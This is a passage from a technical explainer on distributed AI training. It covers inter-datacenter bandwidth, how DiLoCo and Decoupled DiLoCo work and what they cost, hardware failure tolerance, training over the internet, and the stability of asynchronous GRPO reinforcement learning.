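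Some newer networks exceed these estimates. Techstrong IT reports that the network Meta is building for its Prometheus cluster provides 16 to 48 Pbps between each pair of regions. According to Glenn's Digital Garden, a website on supercomputing, Microsoft announced up to 0.4 Pbps for its long-distance AI network in 2025. The table shows how long it would take to transfer the gradient of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model at each bandwidth, excluding the fiber delay.

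| Link | Bandwidth (Pbps) | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| One switch of 2024 | 0.05 | 23 s |
| Microsoft's long-distance network | 0.4 | 2.9 s |
| Between regions, Patel and colleagues' estimate | 1 | 1.2 s |
| Between campuses in a region, Patel and colleagues' estimate | 5 | 0.23 s |
| Epoch AI's 2025 design | 6 | 0.19 s |
| Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030 | 4–20 | 0.06–0.29 s |
| Meta's network for Prometheus | 16–48 | 0.02–0.07 s |

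Meta's links are probably much shorter than those in Epoch AI's ring. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the cluster as several data center buildings in one larger region. Microsoft's 0.4 Pbps would be too slow for the 10 GW design and would extend the 100-day run to about 160 days if communication did not overlap with computation.

All of this depends on dedicated fiber. Over a 10-gigabit business internet connection, one exchange for the 72-trillion-parameter model would take 32 hours. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) argues that plain synchronous training is infeasible over long, low-capacity links because the chips would be idle too long. It proposes using programmable chips in the network to add up gradients on the way. Another approach is to exchange less often, as in DiLoCo.

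### What developers have done so far

Developers have trained several frontier models across more than one data center, but they have published few details about the distances.

| Project | Equipment | Sites | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | Groups of 4,096 TPUs | Several data centers, distances undisclosed | Completed model |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Undisclosed | Several data centers, distances undisclosed | Completed model |
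| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Groups of 8,960 TPUs | Several data centers, distances undisclosed | Completed model |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2025) | 3,072 GPUs | Two, about 1,000 km apart | Completed speed test |
| Muse (2026) | First phase of Meta's Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Completed models |
| Microsoft's Fairwater | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs per site | Two, about 1,100 km apart | Connected, no joint training run disclosed |
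| Full Prometheus | About 1 million GPUs | Several buildings in one region | Planned |

Google trained Gemini Ultra using a method close to the one in Epoch AI's design. Google's technical report, which HackerNoon's *Gemini* reprints in part, describes splitting the model within each group of 4,096 chips and using data parallelism between groups. Google found its network fast enough for ordinary synchronous training.

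Google used the same approach for *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. When one part of the cluster failed, the rest continued at about 97 percent of normal speed, and the run lost tens of seconds per interruption instead of ten minutes or more. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing, although about 4.5 percent of the steps they computed were repeats.

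Training Gemini 2.5 probably didn't require distant sites. Epoch AI estimates from the model's likely training compute that Google used 2 to 20 groups of chips with a total power demand of 20 to 200 megawatts. These groups may have been in two to four neighboring buildings. Patel and colleagues report that Google's data centers around Council Bluffs and Omaha are about 15 miles apart, and that another site is about 50 miles away in Lincoln. Fifty miles of fiber adds only 0.4 milliseconds of delay in each direction.

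OpenAI has confirmed only that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that the distances between sites are not public for either GPT-4.5 or Gemini 1.5. In a paper quoted by Glenn's Digital Garden, OpenAI mentions synchronous jobs that occupy "multiple datacenters in the same grid." Sharing a grid would limit how much extra power this arrangement can provide.

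Nvidia's test is the best public evidence on how distance affects training. Its engineers first trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then moved half of the work to Ashburn. Each site added up its gradients, exchanged the sums with the other site and distributed the total to its own GPUs. The software sent the data in small pieces while the GPUs were still computing. Training ran at over 96 percent of the single-site speed, and utilization fell from 51 to 49 percent.

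Epoch AI's design has about 1,200 times as many GPUs and 210 times as many parameters as Nvidia's test. Nvidia doesn't give the batch size or the bandwidth between the cities, so the test can't show how the slowdown would grow with model size. It does show that 1,000 kilometers is no serious obstacle when the gradient is small enough for the link.

Meta's 2026 models came from a much larger cluster. Meta engineers Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus* that the first phase of Prometheus trained the Muse models, with over 85 percent goodput during pretraining of the Muse Wonder models. Prometheus now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in connected buildings. The engineers don't say how many GPUs or buildings a single run used, and their statement that about a million GPUs will work "in lockstep" describes a plan. Epoch AI estimates in *Meta Prometheus* that the site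 had 471 megawatts of power for computing equipment in October 2026 and will pass one gigawatt in 2028.

Meta had already linked neighboring buildings to fit more chips in one cluster. Oladimeji (2025), in *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*, describes how Meta emptied five adjacent data centers that were in use to house a cluster of 129,000 H100s. *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Glenn's Digital Garden, 2026) lists another with 83,000 GPUs, also in five buildings. Such clusters can hold more chips than a single building, but they still draw all their power from one area.

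Microsoft has gone further by connecting its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft says it laid over 120,000 miles of new fiber in a year because large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job."

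Microsoft hasn't named a model trained across both sites. The network can also distribute separate jobs, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which don't need to exchange gradients between sites at every step. In one training result Microsoft has published for Fairwater, 8,192 GPUs ran a benchmark based on Llama 405B. The description mentions connections within and between racks but none between sites.

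Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are also pursuing networks that join data centers across regions.

### Why developers still prefer one campus

Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to split a run only when they can't find enough power. A campus needs one set of permits and one construction workforce, while a network of sites requires a company to deal with several regulators and get permission to lay cable across state lines. Distributed sites also make it harder to schedule work and save the state of a run, and every long link is another thing that could fail.

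Hardware failures would be a problem whether the run used one campus or 23. After recent improvements, Meta's engineers measured one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 3.7 million GPUs would be interrupted about every 53 seconds. Slow chips also cause losses. Patel and colleagues point out that one chip running 10 percent slower can delay an entire synchronous run by 10 percent.

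A single campus also allows a wider choice of training methods. Any method that works across distant sites works on one campus, but a future method that needs more communication might not work across distant sites. This could matter because a data center lasts through many generations of models. The developer Crusoe says its planned 1.8 GW site in Wyoming could eventually grow to 10 GW.

Several features of the US grid favor splitting a training run across sites. Requests to connect more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build power lines and stations for one very large customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than planned. The highest-capacity US transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. By contrast, Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply 76 GW to new data centers if they reduced their demand for 22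 hours a year.

For these reasons, Epoch AI expects single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and distributed clusters for training above 10 GW. Each site in those clusters would draw from a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts. A developer that can find 5 GW in one place has little reason to split a run.

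## Training with infrequent or asynchronous synchronization (2023 to 2026)

Synchronous training over long distances needs very fast links because the sites exchange gradients at every step. Developers can avoid this need by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and combining the copies only occasionally. Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method of this kind, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), in 2023. DiLoCo and its successors cut traffic between sites a hundredfold or more, and the newest version keeps a run going when hardware fails. But each copy must still take its steps in order and compute each step one layer at a time. These methods therefore move the latency wall only if the copies together can make good use of more tokens per step.

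### One round of DiLoCo

A developer divides the chips into M groups, called learners, and gives each one a complete copy of the model. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe a round as follows:

1. All learners start from the same weights, θ.
2. Each learner takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, usually with the AdamW optimizer, and ends with weights θₘ.
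3. Each learner calculates the difference Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. An all-reduce averages these differences into a single Δ.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every learner starts the next round from the result.

The outer optimizer normally uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' changes into the current one. In the notation of Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, slightly simplified, the update is

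v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η × (Δ + μv)

Here v is the running total of past differences, μ is the share of it that carries over, and η is the outer learning rate.

In an example with two learners, μ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, a single weight starts at 1.00. After 30 steps, one learner has moved it to 0.90 and the other to 0.96, so the differences are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. In the first round v is also 0.07, and the weight falls by 0.5 × (0.07 + 0.063), to 0.934. If the average difference in the second round is only 0.03, v becomes 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.03, or 0.093, and the weight falls by 0.5 × (0.03 + 0.084), or 0.057. This is almost twice as far as the learners moved it on average, because they had moved it in the same direction in the previous round. Setting η to 1 and μ to 0 would average the learners' weights, which gives much worse models.

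Each exchange moves about as much data as an ordinary gradient exchange but happens only once every H steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo worked with up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, a run the size of Llama 3 405B needed 126.5 gigabits per second (Gbps) between sites to keep its chips computing half the time, but only 2 Gbps with DiLoCo and 100 steps between exchanges.

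Longer intervals raise the loss. Horoi and colleagues trained a 178-million-parameter model with eight learners and got a loss of 2.950 with 30 steps between exchanges, 2.976 with 120 and 3.008 with 240. Charles and colleagues found that the increase is smaller for larger models.

### Fragments, overlap and compression

DiLoCo lowers the total traffic, but when the learners communicate, they send the whole model at once and wait for the result. Google DeepMind's *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. With 24 fragments and a cycle of 24 steps, the learners exchange one fragment per step, and peak traffic falls to about a twenty-fourth of DiLoCo's.

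The learners also keep training while a fragment is being sent, and merge the result a few steps later. They send the differences as 4-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Together with the 24-step cycle, the 4-bit format cuts the data sent by a factor of 96 compared with sending a full 16-bit gradient at every step.

Both measures have limits. According to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), the recommended overlap is at most five steps, because quality suffers when the result arrives later. The paper also tested a five-step overlap on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without dividing the weights into fragments. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. Sending only part of the model at a time apparently keeps late updates from destabilizing training.

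*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports how compression affected the validation loss of a 2-billion-parameter model. Compressing from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09 percent, but compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent and to 1 bit by 83 percent. Going below 4 bits therefore offers little benefit without a better compression scheme.

### The cost of more learners

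Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used 20 training tokens per parameter, 30 steps between exchanges and one to eight learners, and tuned the learning rates and batch size separately for each combination. They then extrapolated the best settings to models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table gives the loss with ordinary data parallelism and DiLoCo's percentage difference from it.

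| Parameters | Data parallelism | 1 learner | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

A single learner has no others to synchronize with, so its small advantage must come from the outer momentum step. Adding learners makes the result worse, but less so in larger models. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism as models grow. The trend is clear up to 2.4 billion parameters. Between 2.4 and 10 billion, the penalty for four learners stayed at about 0.3 percent, although the settings for the larger models were predicted and may not have been optimal. DiLoCo compared similarly with data parallelism when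 the team trained on 4 or 16 times as many tokens.

From these results, Epoch AI calculates that going from one learner to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. It extrapolates to a factor of 6 for 10,000 learners, in effect assuming that each eightfold increase in learners multiplies the factor by another 1.5. Charles and colleagues' own joint formula for the loss gives somewhat less favorable factors of 1.6 for eight learners and 9 for 10,000.

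Horoi and colleagues later trained with up to 128 learners, which allows a test over part of that range. They kept the total batch size fixed, as Charles and colleagues did in defining DiLoCo, so each learner's batch shrank as learners were added. The next table shows the factor by which compute would have to grow to match a single learner's loss. The factors are calculated from Horoi and colleagues' losses, using Charles and colleagues' finding that an ordinary model's loss is proportional to its parameter count to the power −0.095, or to compute to the power of about −0.048.

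| Learners | Epoch AI's extrapolation | Measured, 178 million parameters | Measured, 512 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 27 | not tested |

The extrapolation fits well at eight learners. The compute penalty grows at an increasing rate beyond that, and the 512-million-parameter model needed six times the compute with only 64 learners. The conversion is rough, especially for the largest penalties, but that can't explain such a wide discrepancy at 64 learners. A factor of 6 at 10,000 learners therefore looks much too low for DiLoCo in its original form.

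The last two columns suggest that larger models would do better. Part of the penalty comes from very small batches. With 128 learners, each one in the 178-million-parameter experiment processed only 4,096 tokens per step, or two passages of text. A frontier run has a much larger batch, but each learner's share would still be small if 10,000 learners divided it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro's batch of 94.4 million tokens would give each of them about 9,400.

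### Where the penalty comes from

The learners drift apart between exchanges, but this does not fully explain their higher loss. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, tested the effect of drift by making 178-million-parameter learners average their weights after every step, which leaves no time to drift. With AdamW and 64 learners, the loss was still 9.6 percent higher than with ordinary data parallelism.

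The reason is that DiLoCo averages across learners after AdamW has scaled the gradients, whereas data parallelism averages the gradients first. AdamW scales each weight's gradient by dividing it by an estimate of its usual size. In DiLoCo, each learner does this with a noisy gradient from its own small batch, and averaging the results doesn't undo the effect of that noise. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) reaches a compatible result for plain gradient descent, where several learners produce more noise than one at the same total batch size.

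If this explanation is right, an optimizer that spreads the noise evenly over all directions of the update should help. Belilovsky and colleagues trained 512-million-parameter models with 96 learners. Compared with data-parallel training using the same optimizer, the loss was 12 percent higher with AdamW, 7.7 percent higher with Muon, 4.4 percent higher with SOAP and 2.1 percent higher with SPlus. SOAP had the lowest loss in data-parallel training, and a run with 96 learners and SPlus would need about 2.2 times the compute to match it. Epoch AI's rule gives a factor of 2.4 for 96 learners.

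Changing the outer step also helps. Horoi and colleagues found that a few directions tend to dominate the averaged difference, so they rescaled it to have equal strength in every direction. With 128 learners, this reduced the excess loss relative to data parallelism from 16.5 percent to 9.7 percent.

Better optimizers have thus made Epoch AI's estimate plausible again for around 100 learners, but they don't confirm it for 10,000. With the best optimizer at each size, the compute needed in Belilovsky and colleagues' experiments grew from 1.1 times the baseline with 8 learners to 2.2 times with 96. If it kept growing at that rate, 10,000 learners would need about eight times the baseline compute. A company connecting a handful of large sites would need far less extra compute, perhaps none with two learners.

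### Learners that don't wait for one another

In both DiLoCo and its streaming version, every learner must take part in every exchange, so one slow or broken learner holds up all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this requirement.

Each learner trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program, the synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors. When a fragment is due to be synchronized, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. It then collects the fragment from those learners, combines their versions, applies the outer update and sends the result to all learners. Learners that have failed or fallen behind miss that exchange. In most of Google's experiments the quorum was one, with eight learners, 24 fragments and an overlap of two steps.

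A quorum of one would often mean merging the work of a single learner. The synchronizer avoids this by using up the time that the overlap leaves over:

spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to exchange the fragment)

The synchronizer waits for more learners during part of this spare time, without delaying any learner. It gives each learner a weight equal to the tokens it has processed since the last exchange times its average tokens per step, so a learner that has done more work counts for more.

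Google's researchers tested these rules on two generations of the company's TPU chips. The slowest learners ran 18 percent behind the fastest, and the researchers added further random variation. Goodput was 84 percent when the synchronizer waited for all eight learners. It rose to 100 percent with a quorum of one and no extra waiting, but the average score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the short wait raised the score to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100 percent.

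To rejoin after a long absence, a learner copies newer weights from a healthy learner and then applies the updates that arrived during the copying. The rest of the system keeps training throughout.

The researchers also changed how the synchronizer combines the learners' differences. These are almost at right angles, so the average of M of them is shorter than each one by a factor of about √M. The new rule averages their lengths and directions separately, which preserves the length. In a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners, it raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6.

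### Failures on a million chips

To estimate goodput on very large clusters, the team simulated chips that each fail once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds. Each failure removes the failed chip's whole block, and each reconfiguration takes tens of seconds. The table compares ordinary data parallelism, a data-parallel system that continues with the remaining chips after a failure, and Decoupled DiLoCo.

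| Chips | Ordinary data parallelism | Data parallelism that shrinks | 2 learners | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 80% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 54% | 80% | 86% |

Eight learners on a total of 1.2 million chips have the same goodput as the shrinking system on 150,000 chips, because each learner has only 150,000 chips and a failure interrupts only the learner in which it occurs.

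*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, compares the 88 percent figure with the 27 percent figure. The 58 percent figure is the fairer comparison because Google had already trained Gemini 2.5 on a system that kept running after losing part of its cluster.

The simulated chips also fail about six times as often as Meta's GPUs. Meta's engineers measured one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours, or about one per GPU every six years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 195,000 simulated ones. Interpolating in the table gives goodput of about 85 percent for the shrinking system and 97 percent for eight learners. For the 2.5 million GPUs needed to reach the H100's utilization cliff, goodput would be about 75 and 95 percent. Hardware failures would then no longer be the first obstacle to a run of that size. This assumes that large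 clusters can reconfigure in tens of seconds, but Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs lost about three minutes when one group dropped out and returned.

### Model quality and bandwidth

The experiments trained real models on thousands of chips, with artificial failures. The main test trained a dense 5-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens. With failures imitating those of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks and 58.6 percent on image benchmarks. Data parallelism without failures averaged 70.1 and 58.7 percent. Douillard gives overall averages of 64.1 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 percent for data parallelism.

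Other comparisons were also close. In shorter training runs of 5 and 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo matched data parallelism on text but scored 2.1 and 0.9 points lower, respectively, on images. In a much longer run of a 2-billion-parameter model, on 1.3 trillion tokens, Decoupled DiLoCo scored higher on both. Results on individual benchmarks differed by much more than these averages. After identical fine-tuning, the 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored 35 percent on a mathematics test and 19 percent on a knowledge test, compared with 24 and 21 percent for the data-parallel model. Any loss of quality is therefore small up to 9 billion parameters and eight learners.

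The bandwidth comparison comes from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight sites with one-second steps. Data parallelism needs 198 Gbps to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers needs 0.84 Gbps, 236 times less. Exchanging the model in fragments and compressing them accounts for a factor of 96. The rest probably comes from overlapping communication with computation, which gives each exchange nearly two steps to finish, while an ordinary gradient exchange can overlap only with the backward pass.

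The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four U.S. regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Each step took about as long as with all the learners in one data center. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The technical paper gives a range of 10 to 20 times or more and calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because nobody would attempt ordinary data parallelism over such slow links.

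These savings in bandwidth are worth little to a company that can lay its own fiber. The network in Epoch AI's 10 GW design costs less than 0.2 percent as much as the data centers and chips, so a method that needs even 1 percent more compute would cost more than it saves. Such a company would gain more from Decoupled DiLoCo's tolerance of failures. The method also makes it easier to combine chips of different generations.

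### Whether the latency wall moves

A developer with unlimited chips who uses DiLoCo for the largest possible run faces the same minimum time per step as in ordinary synchronous training, because each learner still has to pass its batch forward and backward through all the layers. The learners work in parallel, so a run on D tokens takes D/B sequential steps, where B is the number of tokens that all learners together process per step. With B defined this way, the formula for the latency wall is also the same, and the wall still grows with the square of B. The number of steps between exchanges doesn't appear in the formula, and the number of learners matters only if it allows a larger B.

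DiLoCo removes the extra delay that comes with distance. In Epoch AI's November 2024 example, a fiber delay of 24 milliseconds at every step would lower the latency wall from 2e31 FLOP, the value for a single site, to about 4e29. If the learners exchange data every 30 steps, the delay averages 0.8 milliseconds per step and the wall rises to about 1e31. If the exchange also overlaps with computation, the wall returns to 2e31.

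The utilization cliff also stays roughly where it was, because tensor-parallel traffic and limited memory bandwidth inside each learner determine it.

The learners could exceed the single-site ceiling only by using more tokens per step without wasting them. The table starts from the same example and shows how the wall would move.

| Arrangement | Tokens per step, all learners | Latency wall (FLOP) |
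|---|---|---|
| Ordinary synchronous training | 4 million | 2e31 |
| 8 learners with 0.5 million tokens each | 4 million | 2e31 |
| 8 learners with 1.75 million tokens each | 14 million | 2e32 |
| 8 learners with 4 million tokens each | 32 million | 1e33 |

The last two rows assume that the model still learns as much from each token as before. If that held for any number of learners, the wall would disappear, because a developer could always add more.

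Charles and colleagues provide the best evidence that DiLoCo allows larger batches. Doubling or quadrupling the batch size clearly harmed their data-parallel models but had little effect on DiLoCo with one learner. From fitted trends, they estimate that the best batch size for a 2.4-billion-parameter model is 1.7 times larger with one learner than with data parallelism, and 3.5 times larger with eight. The third row of the table uses the factor of 3.5, which raises the wall about twelvefold before accounting for the slightly higher loss that eight learners reach.

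About two-fifths of that increase in batch size, on a logarithmic scale, already appears with a single learner, which communicates at every step. This part comes from the outer momentum, not infrequent exchanges, so a developer could get it in an ordinary synchronous run. Charles and colleagues' data-parallel baseline also looks weak. Its best batch size grew only as compute to the power 0.14, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured a power of about 0.23 for the critical batch size in ordinary training, which is about the same as Charles and colleagues found with DiLoCo.

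*Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025) compares adding learners with using larger data-parallel batches. Each learner kept the same batch size, so adding learners increased the number of tokens per step. Adding learners improved results at first, but the gains soon leveled off, while larger data-parallel batches and longer training both continued to help. The learners' updates became less similar as their number grew, from 30 percent similarity with two learners to 10 percent with 16.

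Google's researchers ran a similar comparison for Decoupled DiLoCo with a 2-billion-parameter model. They used 16 learners instead of 4 for half of the training compute, which cut the number of sequential steps by 37.5 percent. Validation loss rose by 0.23 percent, compared with 0.07 percent for data parallelism with the same enlarged batches. Data parallelism took longer, however, because the system had to stop and reconfigure.

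Theory gives no reason to expect more. *Demystifying Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) cites a standard guarantee for local SGD, a simpler ancestor of DiLoCo. With R learners that each take T steps, the guarantee promises a speed-up in proportion to R only if

H ≤ T^(1/4) / R^(3/4)

For a run of a million steps, the condition allows about six steps between exchanges with 8 learners and only one with 100. DiLoCo works with much longer intervals, so the condition is stricter than real training requires. Even when it holds, it guarantees only what a larger data-parallel batch could already achieve when gradient noise is the main problem.

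On this evidence, DiLoCo might raise the wall about tenfold, partly through a better optimizer, but nothing suggests that adding learners could replace sequential steps indefinitely. All of these batch-size results come from models with at most 2.4 billion parameters.

### Training over the public internet

Low-communication methods matter most to developers who have no fast links. A home internet connection typically uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 at that speed with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years.

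Several small companies have trained language models on computers scattered across the internet. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens, using 6e22 FLOP. It used DiLoCo with 100 training steps between exchanges and sent the weight changes as 8-bit numbers. The computers typically trained for 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 7 minutes. Epoch AI rates the model as similar to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Alibaba trained with about the same compute around that time, so the method seems to have wasted little compute.

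Pluralis Research instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model with pipeline parallelism, compressing the activations up to a hundredfold. Pipeline parallelism suits home computers because no single computer needs enough memory for the whole model. This run and Nous Research's run for the 40-billion-parameter Consilience were the largest such pretraining runs that Epoch AI knew of in December 2025. They used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models of the time. Covenant AI was then training a 72-billion-parameter model, which would take 6e23 FLOP at the Chinchilla ratio.

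Existing bandwidth could support much larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's network could have trained a model eight times as large, with 64 times the compute, by using 4-bit numbers and sending only the most important quarter of the values. Overlapping communication with training might add another factor of four. Together, these methods would bring the run to about 1.5e25 FLOP if they work well in combination, but nobody had shown that they do at that scale.

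Collecting enough chips is the harder problem. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, delivered about 9e17 FLOP per second, 300 times less than a leading data center. Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects that pooled many computers to judge how far such networks could grow. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4e18 FLOP per second, enough for 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3e27 FLOP.

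The compute used in internet training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in 2031. Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last that long. It thinks internet runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and at 20-fold a year they would reach even the upper limit in less than three years. They would then use 3e27 FLOP, while frontier runs growing fivefold a year would be roughly 20 times larger. Companies with the money for a frontier run have little reason to join such a network, because they can build data centers that do the same work more efficiently.

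## Reinforcement learning and its own serial limits (2025 to 2026)

The ceilings of 2e28 and 2e31 FLOP apply to pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The model must write each attempt one token at a time before learning from it, so a round of RL can take minutes or hours. More chips allow more attempts per round, but they don't shorten the longest attempt.

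### Generating, scoring and updating

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes a group of attempts at the same question. A program scores them, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the correct ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. A gradient step then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all the attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

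Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N, where N is the number of parameters in use. Epoch AI explains that generation still takes more GPU-hours because memory bandwidth limits its speed. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured this for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its reasoning models' attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that updated the weights spent about 75 percent of the time waiting for attempts to be generated.

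### Generation across many sites

Attempts don't depend on one another, so a developer can generate them on separate groups of chips, in different buildings or countries. Each group needs a recent copy of the weights and sends back text, but it doesn't have to exchange gradients or activations with the other groups.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect used this to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Volunteers' computers generated the attempts, and a central cluster updated the weights. Each round used 4,096 attempts, 16 at each of 256 questions. Generation used about four times as much compute as training, partly because the team discarded a question's attempts if they all scored the same. Sending out the 62 gigabytes of new weights took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second.

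Companies with their own data centers can send much less data. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, describes RL on a model with about a trillion parameters. Each update changed the weights only slightly, so the differences compressed to a few gigabytes. Clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them from ordinary cloud storage and needed no direct connection to the training cluster.

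This makes a power-limited developer's problem easier than the 10-gigawatt pretraining design suggests. Epoch AI calls that design a worst case, because in practice much of the compute would go to RL attempts and synthetic data.

### Learning from stale attempts

In synchronous RL, the training chips wait for the slowest attempt, and then the generating chips wait for new weights. Asynchronous RL lets both sets of chips keep working, so the model learns from attempts made with slightly older weights. In INTELLECT-2's main run, sending the weights took 14 minutes, collecting enough checked attempts took another 29, and training took 21, for a total of 64 minutes per round if done one after another. By using attempts from weights two rounds old, the team overlapped these steps and kept the training GPUs busy nearly all the time.

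The drawback is staleness, the number of times the weights have been updated since they generated the attempt. Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on attempts up to four rounds old, and its rewards rose as fast as with synchronous training. That test limited context to 2,048 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter run had no synchronous run to compare it with, so it can't show whether staleness slowed learning at that size.

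Song, Xu and colleagues later found a limit that depends on the learning rate. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), they trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, updating the weights on the generating chips every 8, 16 or 32 gradient steps without correcting for staleness. In unstable runs, rewards rose at first and then suddenly collapsed.

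| Learning rate | New weights every 8 steps | Every 16 steps | Every 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse at step 32 | Collapse at step 32 | Collapse at step 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse at step 64 | Collapse at step 64 | Collapse at step 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Collapse at step 160 | Collapse at step 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | Collapse at step 320 |

Doubling the interval between new weights roughly halved the highest stable learning rate. A lower rate sometimes only postponed the collapse, so a short test can make an unstable setup look safe. Four longer runs of the 3-billion-parameter model, with new weights every 32 steps and even lower learning rates, stayed stable for about 1,400 steps.

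The boundary also depends on the training recipe. Each INTELLECT-2 round contained eight gradient steps, so attempts from two rounds earlier were 16 to 23 steps old. That age multiplied by the run's learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ is about four times the lowest value at which Song and colleagues' models collapsed. Jaghouar and colleagues also restricted the size of updates in other ways, which probably helped. They still saw collapses in their test runs and say that one of these restrictions only delayed instability.

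Corrections designed for staleness let training tolerate older attempts. *GAC* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO collapsed with attempts 32 steps old, while a method that controls how gradients align remained stable. With attempts 16 steps old, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with this method averaged 53.7 percent on reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8 percent for synchronous training. Other correction methods scored 4 to 5 points lower.

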